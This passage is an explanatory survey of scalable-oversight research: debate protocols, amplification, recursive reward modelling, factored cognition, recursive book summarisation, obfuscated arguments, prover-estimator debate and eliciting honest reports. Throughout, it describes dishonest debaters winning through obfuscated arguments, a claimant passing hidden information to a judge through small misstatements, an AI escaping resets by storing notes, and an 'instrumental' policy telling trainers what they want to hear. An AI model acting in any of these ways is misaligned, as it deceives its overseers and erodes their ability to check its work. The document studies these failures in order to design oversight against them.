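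The AI that says the number is odd (the claimant) must also say whether the number is odd or even in each half of the backup. These two statements have to add up to the original claim, so if the claim is false, at least one of them is false. The other AI (the challenger) picks a half that it thinks the claimant got wrong. The claimant then makes the same kind of statement about each half of that half, and so on. After ten steps they are arguing about a single file, and the engineer opens it. If the claimant has told the truth throughout, it wins no matter which halves the challenger picks.

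The same method works for a long computation. The claimant describes the contents of the computer's memory halfway through, and the challenger says whether the error comes before or after that point. About 40 rounds narrow a trillion steps to one. Irving and colleagues showed that debate between perfect players can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which covers every question a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. A judge without debaters can settle only questions in NP, where a correct "yes" comes with a proof short enough to check directly.

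### How many bits the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the debate and from the facts in dispute, to be sure of the right verdict.

Their main technique replaces the repeated halving with a single challenge. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each combine two bits into one. The claimant writes down the output of every gate. The challenger either accepts the list or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs, and checks that one gate. For a circuit with *s* gates, this takes at most

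log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. With a million gates, the gate's number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in total. With a trillion gates, the judge reads 43.

The technique also works when the debate itself is too long to read. The claimant writes out every step the judge would have taken to decide the debate, and the challenger points to a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with some extra advice allowed for each input length. They also prove that if an answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits.

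For a million-bit input, that minimum is about 20. The paper's conclusion says that around 20 queries are enough for such an input regardless of the problem's complexity, but the theorem is weaker, since it allows any fixed multiple of log *n*. For a circuit with *n*² gates, the bound is already 43.

The judge does little work, but the claimant has to write out a million gate values and the challenger has to find the wrong one. The theory assumes both have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether debates between real language models would need so few queries.

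### Human judgement as an oracle

Many disputes depend on something no circuit can compute, such as whether a study has a serious flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as an oracle that anyone can query but nobody can inspect. The oracle can also represent search results or sensor readings. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem, while the judge needs far less.

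If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the judge needs only a constant number of queries, however long the computation is. The claimant writes out the whole computation, the challenger names a faulty step, and the judge checks that step.

People don't always agree, so a second protocol allows the oracle's answers to be random. At each step, the claimant states the probability that the next bit will be 1. When the step is a question to the oracle, this is the probability of a "yes". The two debaters then each supply part of a random number, so that neither controls it, and use it to choose the bit. If the challenger disputes a probability, the judge puts that one question to the oracle many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with the claimant's probability.

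Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI reviewing research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The AI excludes a study as flawed and estimates a 75% chance that a person would agree. If the other AI objects, human raters examine that study, and the first AI wins if close to 75% of them agree that it is flawed.

The number of queries the judge needs depends on how sensitive the final answer is to the oracle. If changing every oracle probability by at most a small amount *e* changes the probability of the final answer by less than *K* × *e*, the number of queries is proportional to *K*². The length of the computation matters only if it makes *K* larger. In the worst case, *K* grows as fast as the number of steps, and the method saves no queries.

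A constant number of queries can still be enormous. With *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge sample the disputed step about 20 million times, because the judge must detect errors of well under one percentage point in the claimed probability. The exact figure isn't important, since a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean uses different constants, but no overseer could collect nearly that many ratings of one caffeine study.

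The judge's tolerance for small errors also lets the claimant pass the judge information unrelated to the question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a claimant can do this by misstating each probability by too little to lose the debate, and that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The guarantee of a correct verdict therefore doesn't cover the judge's other beliefs formed while reading the debate. They propose checking for deviations that persist over several rounds, which gives the judge more work.

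### A challenger who doesn't know where the lie is

So far the challenger has had to find the false step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a protocol that doesn't require this.

Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the 99 papers in a field support it, and the claimant says that 66 do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 papers support it, so the claimant is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has a better than one in four chance of picking one of these errors. But if the claimant says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error could change the conclusion, and a random pick might have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. Under the protocol, a claimant who relies on such a fragile argument loses immediately.

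Li and colleagues measure fragility with a quantity from computer science called fractional block sensitivity. Each supporting statement *i* gets a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more, chosen so that any set of statements whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, *ρ*, is the smallest possible sum of the weights. In the first case, each of the 66 statements gets a weight of 1/17, so *ρ* is 66/17, about 3.9. In the second, each of the 50 gets a weight of 1, so *ρ* is 50.

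The challenger picks a statement with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, reversing all the false statements would correct it, so their weights add up to at least 1. The challenger therefore picks a false statement with probability at least 1/*ρ*. The claimant must then defend the chosen statement with a new set of statements, and this continues for *d* levels until the judge looks up one fact. The chance of catching a lie in one run is therefore at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ.

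With *ρ* at most 4 and three levels, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the debate 191 times, with one lookup each time, would give the overseer a 95% chance of catching it. Checking every fact could take 99³ lookups, or nearly a million.

An earlier method, prover-estimator debate, guaranteed correct results only on average over many questions, while this method's guarantee applies to each question separately. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if the judge can only query the oracle and the facts at the bottom are all distinct. A checker that makes *m* queries will accept some false claim with a probability within *m*/*ρ*ᵈ of its probability of accepting a true one.

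The challenger needs to understand how the argument fits together, but the proof doesn't require it to know any of the facts. The protocol could therefore help when only the claimant has read the source, provided the judge can look up the last fact. The drawback is that an honest claimant loses if the truth is fragile, meaning that changing one fact would make the claim false. For example, one corrupt file would falsify "All 1,024 files are intact". A challenger who had read the files could name the corrupt file if there were one.

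### When nobody can look up the disputed fact

All of these protocols assume that the judge can look up the disputed fact and that the answer will be right.

Suppose one of the 1,024 files is on a storage system that the engineer can't reach. The two AIs agree about the other 1,023 files, but one says this file is corrupt and the other says it is intact. The debate narrows to that file in ten steps. The engineer then knows which fact would settle the dispute but can't check it.

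*Debate is efficient with your time* proves that a longer debate would not help. The proof uses two worlds that differ in one bit, which changes the correct answer. Each debater says what it would honestly say in the world where its own answer is right. The transcript is therefore the same in both worlds, although a different debater is lying in each. A judge who doesn't read the bit must reach the same verdict in both worlds, and so is wrong in one.

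This is the same problem that the admissibility test detects, with the transcript as part of the observation channel. A real liar may fail to imitate an honest debater perfectly, and the debate then provides some information. But the guarantee no longer holds, and the judge has to rely on the liar making mistakes.

Sometimes the judge could look up the fact but isn't supposed to know it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of a company whose AI has designed a drug. A possible partner wants to know that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests, but its structure is a trade secret. The partner would have to submit the molecule to repeat the tests.

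They model this as a huge table of random test results, with one row for each possible molecule. The company claims that some row contains only passes. If the partner never asks about the row the company has in mind, a company with a real molecule and one that invented its results can send the same messages. A reliable partner must therefore ask about that row, which reveals the molecule. So no protocol can keep the secret for every question of this kind, and Chiesa and colleagues extend this result to debate.

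Their solution is for the laboratory to sign each result. The company can then prove cryptographically to the partner that it holds valid signed results, without revealing the molecule. The signature comes from the laboratory that produced the facts, whereas signing an agent's own log protects only what the agent chose to write. The partner no longer needs an honest debater, but it has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results.

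### When the lookup gives the wrong answer

Even a rare error in the oracle can decide a debate, because a debater chooses which fact the judge checks. Suppose a computation relies on 1,000 lookups and the oracle always gets the same one wrong. A random check would rarely catch the error, but a dishonest challenger who knows about it can dispute that step every time and win. Asking the oracle again doesn't help if it repeats the mistake. The 2023 protocol allows for disagreement between people, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave consistent errors as an open problem.

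Random errors are also a problem when the judge repeats a debate many times. If the oracle wrongly contradicts a true statement 1% of the time, an honest claimant has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 191 runs in the earlier example. The overseer would have to accept some losses and would then need more runs to catch lies.

One solution is to rely only on conclusions that hold despite some mistakes. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call a computation robust if changing a small share of the oracle's answers would not change the result, so errors below that share do no harm. They suggest making human judgements robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

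Robustness also removes the need for a second debater. Chen and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that one of two AIs will be truthful. If a single AI reports a false result for a robust computation, more than the permitted share of its claimed oracle answers must be wrong, so the judge can probably find an error by checking a random sample. For example, if a false result requires more than 10% of the answers to be wrong, 29 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding an error. The judge also needs a proof that the AI combined the answers correctly, and the AI must not be able to change its answers after learning which ones the judge will check.

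*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second requirement by saving the AI's state and restoring it before each question, so that no answer can depend on the judge's other questions. They tested this on majority votes of up to 67 million oracle answers. The judge needed a median of about 76 queries, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. This was faster than computing the vote directly only for more than about seven million answers. The guarantee fails if the AI can store notes somewhere the overseer doesn't reset.

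The oracle in that test was a network like the judge in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment. That judge was often wrong when it was given only a few random pixels. The proof establishes what the network output, not which digit is in the image. Likewise, a proof that relies on human judgement can establish only what people would say.

### Giving an AI judge a few fact checks

In the protocols above, the rules determine which fact the judge looks up and how the answer affects the verdict. A small experiment from 2026 left both to the judge, and checking a few facts made its verdicts worse.

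The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write three page-length descriptions of invented continents, including their politics and history, and then generated 106 questions about them. Each question required several facts and had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economic position relative to its rival's.

Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated each question, with one told to argue for the wrong answer. Each made three statements. The judge, which was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, read the debate but not the description. It could ask an oracle, another copy of the 70B model, a limited number of questions about whether the description supported a particular assertion. The oracle could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

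The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the 20-query figure, which comes from only 39.

| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

The stronger judge was wrong more than four times as often with one query as with none. The smaller judge's increase in errors with one query could easily be due to chance, but its increase with two is less likely to be. The perfect score with 20 queries doesn't show that 20 queries were better than none, because a judge that was wrong 1.9% of the time would have nearly an even chance of making no mistakes in 39 debates.

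The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries but incorrectly with them, and found two causes. The first, which occurred in about 60% of these cases for the stronger judge, was that the oracle answered "no" when the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the party had paid but didn't mention a dispute. The oracle should have answered "not addressed", but its "no" made the honest debater appear to be lying.

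In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then took the oracle's confirmation as support for the wrong answer.

A better oracle would fix much of the first problem. The second could occur even with a perfect oracle, because a debater who expects fact checks can fill an argument with true but irrelevant statements. One remedy would be for the debaters to agree before each lookup on what a "yes" and a "no" would mean for the verdict, though the experiment didn't test this.

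The models were small and already old, and the dishonest debater was not very persuasive. The stronger judge was right 98% of the time without checking any facts, so queries could raise its accuracy by at most two percentage points but could lower it by much more. Judges were wrong much more often after debate in the experiments with hidden stories, so a few lookups might have been more useful there.

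### When a person makes the checks

People also make mistakes with a good source in front of them. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person reviewing one AI's claim without an opposing debater. The AI can explain itself at length, but only passed checks count towards acceptance. A single failed check or running out of time leads to rejection.

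Two numbers describe how reliable a check is. The first, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly. The second, *c*, is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then fails with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*), so its chance of passing is at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

This assumes the worst case, in which a false claim always passes a botched check. Each pass multiplies an evidence score, which starts at 1, by the inverse of this number. The person accepts the claim only when the score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit holds whatever the AI says, even if it adapts its answers to earlier questions.

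A true claim can also fail a check, because the AI might answer inadequately or the person might make a mistake. If *a* is the lowest chance that an honest AI answers adequately, a true claim passes each check with probability at least *a* × *c*.

Suppose an AI multiplies two 20-by-20 matrices, **A** and **B**, and claims that the result is **C**. A reviewer can pick a random list of zeros and ones, multiply it by **B** and then by **A**, and compare the result with the same list multiplied by **C**. If **C** is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so *q* is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues assume that *a* is 0.99 and that *c* starts slightly above 0.99 and falls a little with each check. The table shows what these values imply.

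| Checks passed | Evidence score | Highest chance that a false claim gets this far | Lowest chance that a true claim gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 50.4% | 98.2% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 25.4% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 12.8% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 15.5 | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 30.7 | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The score passes 20 at the fifth check, so the reviewer accepts the claim. Requiring a sixth check would lower the guarantee for true claims below this example's 90% target. The reviewer could instead multiply the matrices in full, which would expose any error if done correctly. But Zhang and colleagues assume that a person does this correctly only 93.8% of the time, so a false claim could get through 6.2% of the time. This comparison depends on assumed numbers. If full multiplication took half the mental effort they estimate, it would also meet both targets. A false claim could then get through at most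 3.4% of the time, about the same as with the five small checks, and a true claim would pass at least 96.6% of the time.

Small checks are a poor choice when each one is unlikely to find the error. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, and an organiser checks one at random, with a 90% chance of doing it correctly. If only one requirement fails, the organiser needs 332 such checks to reach a score of 20. A correct schedule would have almost no guaranteed chance of passing them all. Going through the whole list once would be much better.

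The formula also covers evidence that can't settle the claim. If a log looks the same for an intact file and a corrupt one, a reviewer who reads it correctly passes both, so *q* is 1. Each pass then multiplies the score by 1, so the reviewer never accepts the claim, however many times they read the log.

Someone still has to find values for *q* and *c*. Sometimes *q* can be derived mathematically, as it is for the matrices. The value of *c* must hold even if the AI presents accurate information in a way that makes mistakes more likely, so an average success rate from a user study wouldn't be enough. Zhang and colleagues did not test any human reviewers.

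They reported simulations in which one AI questioned another without prescribed checks or an evidence score. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of 198 deliberately wrong answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 18 of 198 when Sonnet was told it faced a smaller model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged, compared with 25.0% of its right ones. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 questioned by Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the same questions, but Gemini still accepted 36.9% of the wrong first answers, compared with 73.5% of the right ones.

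## Splitting a question so that no overseer needs the whole context

The debates in the last section narrowed a dispute to one fact for the judge to check. Decomposition also breaks the problem into small pieces, but someone answers every piece and someone else combines the answers. No overseer has to read the whole source, as long as the answers being combined contain everything that matters.

### Iterated amplification

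Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification for training an AI on questions that no person could answer alone. A person receives a question, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, and asks the AI smaller ones, such as how much each design would cost to build. The person reads each reply before asking the next question, and answers the original question after a fixed number of smaller ones. The AI then trains to predict the answers the person gave with its help.

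An untrained AI gives useless replies, so at first the person can answer only easy questions. Once the AI learns to copy those answers, it can help the person answer slightly harder questions, and then learn those answers too. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Beth Barnes described each new model as imitating a deeper tree of helpers. The first model imitates a person doing small tasks alone, the next imitates that person working with the first model, and so on.

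The way the person splits questions and combines replies is the only standard for a good answer, because nobody gives the AI correct answers or a score to maximise. The AI therefore also has to learn the person's value judgements, such as how much disruption to accept for a new railway.

In the experiments, the AI had the whole source, and a simple program stood in for the person. The program saw only its own questions and the replies. In one task, the source was a list of 64 items, each pointing to another, and the question might be which item you would reach after following 63 pointers. The program asked where the first 31 pointers led, then where the next 31 led from there, and then looked up one more pointer. Smaller questions were split in the same way until only single pointers remained, and the program always got correct answers to those.

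The AI learned five such tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question. But these questions split neatly, and every lookup was reliable. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world questions.

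### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) introduced recursive reward modelling, in which AI helpers assist a person in judging another AI's work, whereas the helpers in amplification contribute to an answer. The person first trains an AI on a task simple enough to judge unaided, using a reward model as in RLHF. That AI then helps the person judge a second AI on a harder task, the second helps judge a third, and so on.

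For example, a person training an AI to write fantasy novels would take far too long to read every draft. Instead, AI helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the person rates the novel from their reports. Each helper's task is easier than writing a novel, and the person can train the helpers in the same way.

The person's list of things to check has to be complete. If no helper checks whether the plot is copied from another book, the novelist AI has no reason to avoid copying. One suggestion is to have one AI propose the list and another look for omissions. It is also unclear whether mistakes grow from one stage to the next. A helper that overlooks plot holes would teach the novelist AI to ignore them, and that AI might later help judge something else.

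### Can people judge one step at a time?

Both methods assume that someone who sees only a small part of a problem can do useful work on it. The research organisation Ought (2018) studied this assumption under the name "factored cognition", which means splitting a hard question among workers "who don't know the big picture". For example, to find out whether a medical trial used a placebo, one worker might pick out the paragraphs that mention placebos and another might judge a single paragraph.

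Ought (2020) tested the idea with people and film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step, such as one smaller claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step seemed sound.

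There were 49 claims, 24 of them true. With the most favourable settings for combining the judges' estimates, the method accepted 10 true claims and one false one, for an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and two other settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance.

Some errors came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The review called them "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. Other remarks scattered through the review showed that they were adults, but no short quotation made this clear. In another review, a paragraph describing the film was positive as a whole, although no single sentence conveyed much about the film's quality.

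Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing. This contributed to eight of the nine cases in which the method accepted a false claim under one setting. The second expert could reply only with quotations, so had no way to point out that an argument had skipped a step. Ought suggested allowing written objections, which would make the method more like debate.

### Summarising a book that the overseer hasn't read

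In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used decomposition to train a model on a much longer task. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. While working on one part, it could also read its summaries of earlier parts.

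People trained the model on one step at a time. They wrote example summaries, then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and reinforcement learning rewarded the kind they preferred. They judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks took.

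For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% received a 5. Summaries written by people sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average.

Whole-book summaries scored lower than the model's work on any single step, because errors from every level ended up in the final text. Training the model on all levels of the summary tree worked no better than training it on only the first dozen or so passages of each book and the summary that combined them.

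The summaries often read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned the presidency. Other errors arose because the model had too little context. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model reported a marriage proposal.

Anyone who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it through the tree to the original passage. This makes invented or distorted facts fairly easy to check, but it doesn't help with omissions, because there is no statement to trace. Wu and colleagues worried that the final summary could miss themes that build up through many small details, such as a growing resentment, when each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary.

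Current models no longer need to summarise a novel in parts because they can read it all at once. But a person with ten minutes still can't, so whether people can supervise long work in parts remains an important question.

### Two details that nobody connects

An engineer wants to know whether last week's backup can be restored. The log is too long to read, so a program divides it into 200 sections, two of which contain the facts that matter. The program gives each section to a separate worker, either a person or an AI, to summarize, and other workers combine the summaries.

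| Section | What the worker sees | What the worker writes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (Monday) | 300 settings, including one that says the backup uses encryption key K-17 | "Backup settings loaded without errors" |
| 170 (Friday) | The permanent deletion of 40 old keys, including the only copy of K-17 | "Routine clean-up finished without errors" |

According to the final summary, the week passed without errors. The engineer concludes that the data can be restored, but nobody can decrypt them without K-17.

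Both workers wrote accurate and sensible summaries. Someone comparing each summary with its section would probably approve of both, and Wu and colleagues told their raters to mark summaries down for unnecessary small details. Training on such ratings would teach workers to keep leaving out facts like these.

If the clean-up had spared K-17, the final summary would be the same. The claim "The data can be restored" is therefore inadmissible for an engineer who sees only the summary, even though the full log shows whether it is true. Everyone in this example was able to understand the evidence, but the necessary information was lost before it reached the engineer.

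One remedy is to give every worker the engineer's question. The worker with section 12 would then have a reason to mention the key. The worker with section 170 might still write only that 40 old keys had been deleted, but the engineer could now ask all 200 workers whether their section mentions K-17. The two rounds would take 400 small tasks. Iterated amplification allows this follow-up because the person reads each reply before choosing the next question.

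In a small test with 100 questions about books and film scripts, Wu and colleagues showed the model the question at every step of summarizing. The resulting summaries contained enough to answer 29 questions correctly, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. However, the model had to process the whole text again for each question. Even a perfect method would have scored well below 100, because many of the questions seemed to be about a different book from the one the model was given.

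The engineer's follow-up works only because the engineer knows that an encrypted backup is useless without its key. Someone who didn't know which kinds of facts might combine could give a worker every pair of sections, but 200 sections make 19,900 pairs. If the answer depended on three details, there would be about 1.3 million groups of three sections.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

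Even if no details are lost, a long argument can contain a mistake that neither side can locate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report finding this problem when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither knew which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration concerns a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but no publicly known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors into a lower and an upper range, then claims that the lower range contains no factor and that the upper range contains none either. At least one of these two claims about the ranges must be false, but the honest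 debater can't tell which. If it could tell, it could keep halving the range until it found a factor.

In the earlier dispute about 1,024 backup files, the challenger had read the files and could name the corrupt one. Here, everyone can see the number, but neither debater can factor it.

The judge hears one debater say that every step is very probably right, and the other say that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge would hear much the same thing if the argument were sound and the critic dishonest. Checking a few steps at random doesn't help, because nearly all the steps are correct in both cases.

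Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to point to one means little. The physics arguments were harder to expose because they looked like ordinary ones. To build one, the dishonest debater chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater then supports that claim the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

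Honest arguments can be just as unwieldy. In two that the researchers wrote out for comparison, about 30 steps covered less than half of the argument, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a step for the honest side to win.

They conclude that an overseer can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw in it. That is true of short arguments, and of long ones that would fail only if many steps were wrong. They believe that many important decisions have no justification of either kind, and that the problem limits amplification as well as debate. An overseer who could check enough steps at random wouldn't need a complicated debate, because the debaters could write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate human judgement could check them.

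### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely the claims are to be true. A round works as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones.
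2. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false answers to the smaller claims.
3. A random draw from those probabilities determines whether the current claim would be true. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
4. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims for the next round.

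In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw. Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses, and the stakes rise each round.

In the factoring example, the estimator's probabilities reflect the fact that the number isn't prime. The estimator gives the lower and upper ranges each a 50% chance of being empty, but no chance that both are. If the prover picks a range and halves it, the estimator gives each new half a 75% chance of being empty. After ten splits, it gives the remaining range a 99.9% chance of being empty.

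The prover can now bet that this range is empty. If a factor is equally likely to be in any of the 1,024 ranges, the prover gains about 0.001 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and loses about 0.999 in the other, so the average gain is zero. The estimator achieves this without knowing where the factor is, by reporting its uncertainty honestly.

The same rule makes an honest prover's task harder. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 50 claims that all have to be true. A dishonest estimator could say that each claim has a 98% chance of being true but that exactly one is false, so the conclusion must be wrong. The honest prover can challenge any of the 50 probabilities, but each is off by only two percentage points.

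Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that if each supporting claim has at most an *ε* chance of error, the conclusion has at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of changing. *ρ* is the same measure of fragility that Li and colleagues use in their debate protocol. In the earlier example, where two-thirds of the papers in a field supported an assumption, *ρ* was about 4, so a 5% chance of error in each paper would mean at most a 20% chance that the conclusion changes. For the argument with 50 necessary claims, *ρ* is 50. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability differently, and the 2026 paper corrects it.

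The theorem has two parts. If the prover knows the answers to its own smaller claims and its argument is stable, it can earn an average of at least

1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹,

where *d* is the number of times the argument splits. But whatever strategy a prover uses, some estimator can keep its average reward to at most

(share of correct answers)/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*,

where *η* is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. With *ρ* = 4 and three splits, an honest prover can earn at least 1/256. A prover that is right half the time can earn at most 1/512 plus the margin. This second limit holds even if the prover uses unstable or obfuscated arguments.

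Under these conditions, a prover trained to maximise its reward against an estimator that responds as well as possible should answer nearly every question correctly. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the overseer can't be sure of the verdict in any one debate.

The method rejects some true answers because the only arguments the prover can find for them are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. A single bad step can invalidate a mathematical proof, so they suggest checking proofs with a program such as Lean and using debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

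The estimator may also need an enormous amount of computation. For a guarantee of 95% correct answers in the example with *ρ* = 4 and three splits, the bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of about 655 million. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split, so each split can contain only a few. This is only an upper bound, so a smaller estimator could be enough. To show that a suitable estimator exists, the proof uses a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it in practice. Ordinary training would have to find the estimator some other way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

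Stability also doesn't solve the problem of the missing encryption key. The protocol ends with a human judging one small claim, and somebody must have the evidence needed to judge it. If the prover never mentions K-17, an estimator that hasn't read the log can only allow that something may be missing.

### Knowledge that small steps may not reach

Christiano, who helped develop both amplification and debate, doubts that either is enough alone. He expects AI systems to acquire some knowledge that people and their assistants would never produce by working in small steps. An AI trained to imitate those people would not learn to report it, and a debater might have no argument for it that a judge could check. Similarly, an experienced programmer's intuition that some code will be hard to maintain may be right, even if the programmer can offer little support for it except that similar hunches have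 usually been right.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* offers a reply from the theory of computation. Human judgement and an AI's reasoning are both computations. Under a common assumption called the extended Church–Turing thesis, one can therefore imitate the other with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps. A version of the AI's reasoning in steps that people can judge should therefore exist, but its length is a problem. If the AI takes a million steps and the human version takes the square of that number, the human version has a trillion steps.

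Debaters could try to expand only the part in dispute. If an AI's reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 human-sized steps to explain, writing everything out would take a million steps. If an opponent can name the faulty step, the debaters need only the original 1,000 steps and the 1,000 that explain the disputed one. But if the opponent knows only that some step is wrong, the debaters may have to expand every step, which is the obfuscation problem.

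One proposed workaround is to let the opponent set similar problems whose answers it already knows. In the factoring dispute, the honest debater could multiply two primes it has chosen and ask the other debater which range contains the smaller prime. A debater who fails this test probably doesn't know whether the original ranges are empty either. This works only for some kinds of problem.

The reply also seems to miss part of Christiano's point. Someone with unlimited patience could check every multiplication inside a neural network and confirm that the network predicts a disk failure, but that wouldn't establish whether the disk will fail. Barnes and Christiano make a similar point about human experts, who may trust a concept because of long experience rather than an argument built from simpler ideas.

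Christiano and colleagues' paper on amplification suggests another reply, that the trained AI doesn't have to reason in small steps. Training discards the tree of questions, and the AI may learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, which could make it much faster than the team it imitates. But it is still trained to give the team's answers, so training doesn't reward insights the team would never reach.

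When Christiano raised the objection in 2020, he still considered amplification the best concrete strategy available. It can narrow the differences in speed, size and experience between people and the AI they supervise, even if some knowledge remains out of reach.

Barnes and Christiano suggest looking for ways to trust what a model has learned from data without justifying each conclusion through debate. An overseer can examine the model's track record on predictions that people can eventually check, such as which disks will fail. The overseer has no such record for facts that nobody can ever check, such as what Alice is thinking, and would need another reason to believe the model's report.

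## Getting honest reports of facts that only the AI knows

Debate and decomposition both end with a person checking a small piece of evidence. For some questions, such as what someone is thinking, no one can check even a small piece. An overseer could still try to train the model to report what it knows, but would have to reward each report without knowing the answer.

### Why the most believable answer can score best

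Suppose a model predicts Alice's words very well, and its trainers want it to say whether she is happy. They can't check the answer, so they reward answers that sound plausible and fit the facts they can check. Christiano compares two policies the model might learn. An honest policy translates the model's internal picture of Alice into words. An "instrumental" policy works out which answer the trainers would most like to hear and gives that instead.

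The trainers' reactions are observable, so a model that predicts people well can predict those too. The instrumental policy can give the model's best estimate when the trainers can check it, and the most convincing story when they can't. It therefore scores at least as well as honesty, and better whenever the truth looks wrong to the trainers. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives the example of a model that predicts Bob will refuse ice cream because Bob refuses it every third day. The trainers might be more convinced by the explanation that Bob refuses ice cream on cold days and today is cold.

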